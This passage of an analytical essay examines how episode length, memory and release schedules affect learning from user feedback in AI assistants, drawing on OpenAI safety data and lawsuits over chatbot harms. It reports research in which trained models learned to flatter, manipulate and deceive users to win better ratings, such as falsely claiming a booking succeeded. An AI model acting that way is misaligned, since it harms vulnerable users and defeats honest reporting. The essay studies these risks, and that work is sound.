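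At that scale, a release can do serious harm that a trial would probably miss. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in a million in its first week. A trial with 100,000 users has a 90 percent chance of finding no cases. If the version then goes to all 1.2 billion users, it harms about 1,200 of them that week. If it goes to 1 percent of them first, it harms about 12, and the company has a chance to stop the release. This assumes that the company can recognise the harm within the week and connect it to the model.

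### Conversations that continue

A new conversation clears the text on the screen but not the effects of the last conversation on the user, who may have come out of it more upset, more dependent on the assistant or more convinced of a false idea. If the assistant remembers nothing, it can't distinguish between two people who open with the same harmless question but are in very different states.

Memory makes some of that state visible. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research on keeping safeguards in force across conversations, so that ChatGPT would still take a user's suicidal thoughts into account after the user opens a new chat. This requires OpenAI to stop assuming that each chat is a fresh start.

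Memory can also carry harm from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Even a perfect memory wouldn't fix the regret measure. As in the warehouse without resets, an assistant that has made a user dependent can have zero regret from then on if it does as well as possible with a dependent user.

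Some newer products have no obvious place to end an episode. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents for "ongoing responsibilities", known as dots. *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes them as assistants that have their own computer and browser in the cloud and keep working when nobody is watching. In its example, a competitor launches a rival product after working hours, and the user phones the dot, which rewrites the user's own launch plans overnight. If a dot deletes the wrong file on Monday, the file is still missing on Tuesday, so a single run without resets describes its work better than a series of episodes.

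### Harm after the chat ends

Some users are already at risk when they start typing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
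| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. At the same rate, about 1.8 million out of 1.2 billion people would have such conversations each week. None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Many people may turn to it because they are already in distress, and it may help some of them.

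OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the estimates a lot because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 0.15 percent of users are at risk, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Only about one in eight flagged users would be at risk, so a company that used the flags as a reward signal would mostly be training its model on false alarms.

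Experts can't supply a clean signal either. In OpenAI's evaluations, clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. They still found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new version scored 91 percent and the previous GPT-5 scored 77 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9 percent isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The test also measures only the quality of the answer, not what happened to the person afterwards.

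Families and states have sued over harms they attribute to chatbots. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

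In October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises their main charge as OpenAI making false claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

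OpenAI disputes these allegations. In its reply to a suit over a California teenager's suicide, it blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The order that coordinated the twelve cases was procedural, as was a federal judge's refusal in April 2026 to pause a separate wrongful death case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT had caused a death.

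The harm the plaintiffs describe often extends beyond one conversation. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the exchanges persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published in December 2026). The case that the federal judge refused to pause concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, and a related state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing of his mother. If it did, part of the loss fell on someone outside the conversation, and no rating by the user could have recorded that loss.

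### When approval changes the user

Lengthening the episode, the usual remedy for harm that appears late, can make matters worse when the reward is user approval. Suppose a user rates candid answers 0.7. The user rates flattery only 0.6 in the first conversation, because it seems odd, but comes to like it and rates it 0.8 after that. If each conversation is a separate episode, an assistant meeting this user for the first time will prefer the candid answer. If ten conversations make one episode, it will prefer flattery, which earns $0.6 + 9 \times 0.8 = 7.8$ while candour earns 7.0.

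Lengthening the episode gives the assistant a reason to change the user's taste, even when the episode is only three conversations long. Policy regret, which accounts for how the agent's actions change later episodes, also favours flattery here because flattery raises ratings. Both remedies depend on the reward measuring what matters.

An assistant can learn manipulation without long episodes if some users are already susceptible, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-like chats, help with bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better feedback, for example by telling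 them that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

In one experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. If manipulation raised the susceptible users' ratings from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall average would rise by only 0.008, and the company would take it for a small improvement. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

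Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and bad advice can't harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 human participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many relationships suffered, but it does show approval and harm rising together after very little contact with the model.

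### Conversation, user or release

An episode could be a conversation, a user's whole history or a release.

| Unit | How many there are | What carries over to the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or single request | Over 400 million requests a day for Tab alone | The user's state, files and the assistant's memory |
| User's whole history | One per person, lasting years | Little, unless users influence one another |
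| Release | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, or up to one every five hours for Composer | All the users, with whatever earlier releases did to them |

Treating each conversation as an episode works well for short, checkable tasks whose results someone can undo. There is plenty of data, feedback is quick, and most of the regret theory applies at least roughly. It works poorly when a person comes back every evening for advice about their life.

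A user's whole history is the right unit for judging what an assistant does to them, because it includes harm that builds up over months. But a company can't learn much from whole histories in time, because if each lasts five years, more than a billion will be under way before the first one ends, like the parallel episodes of a service with delayed outcomes. And as with patients, a fresh start with the next user doesn't help the previous one. For an assistant that acts on one person's behalf for years, guarantees for a single life are more relevant, such as those for agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

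A release is the unit that a company chooses and can withdraw. Five releases are far too few for a useful regret bound. Even with two options, $\sqrt{SAK}$ is about 3.2 out of a possible 5. A new version every five hours gives about 1,750 a year, and the same formula then allows an average loss of about 3 percent. That comparison makes fast updates look better than they are, because it assumes that the company knows how one version went before it releases the next. If a harm takes a month to be noticed, Composer's schedule would allow 144 more versions in the meantime, each trained on reactions to the one before. The company would have to work out which version introduced the fault, and restoring the previous one would probably not remove it.
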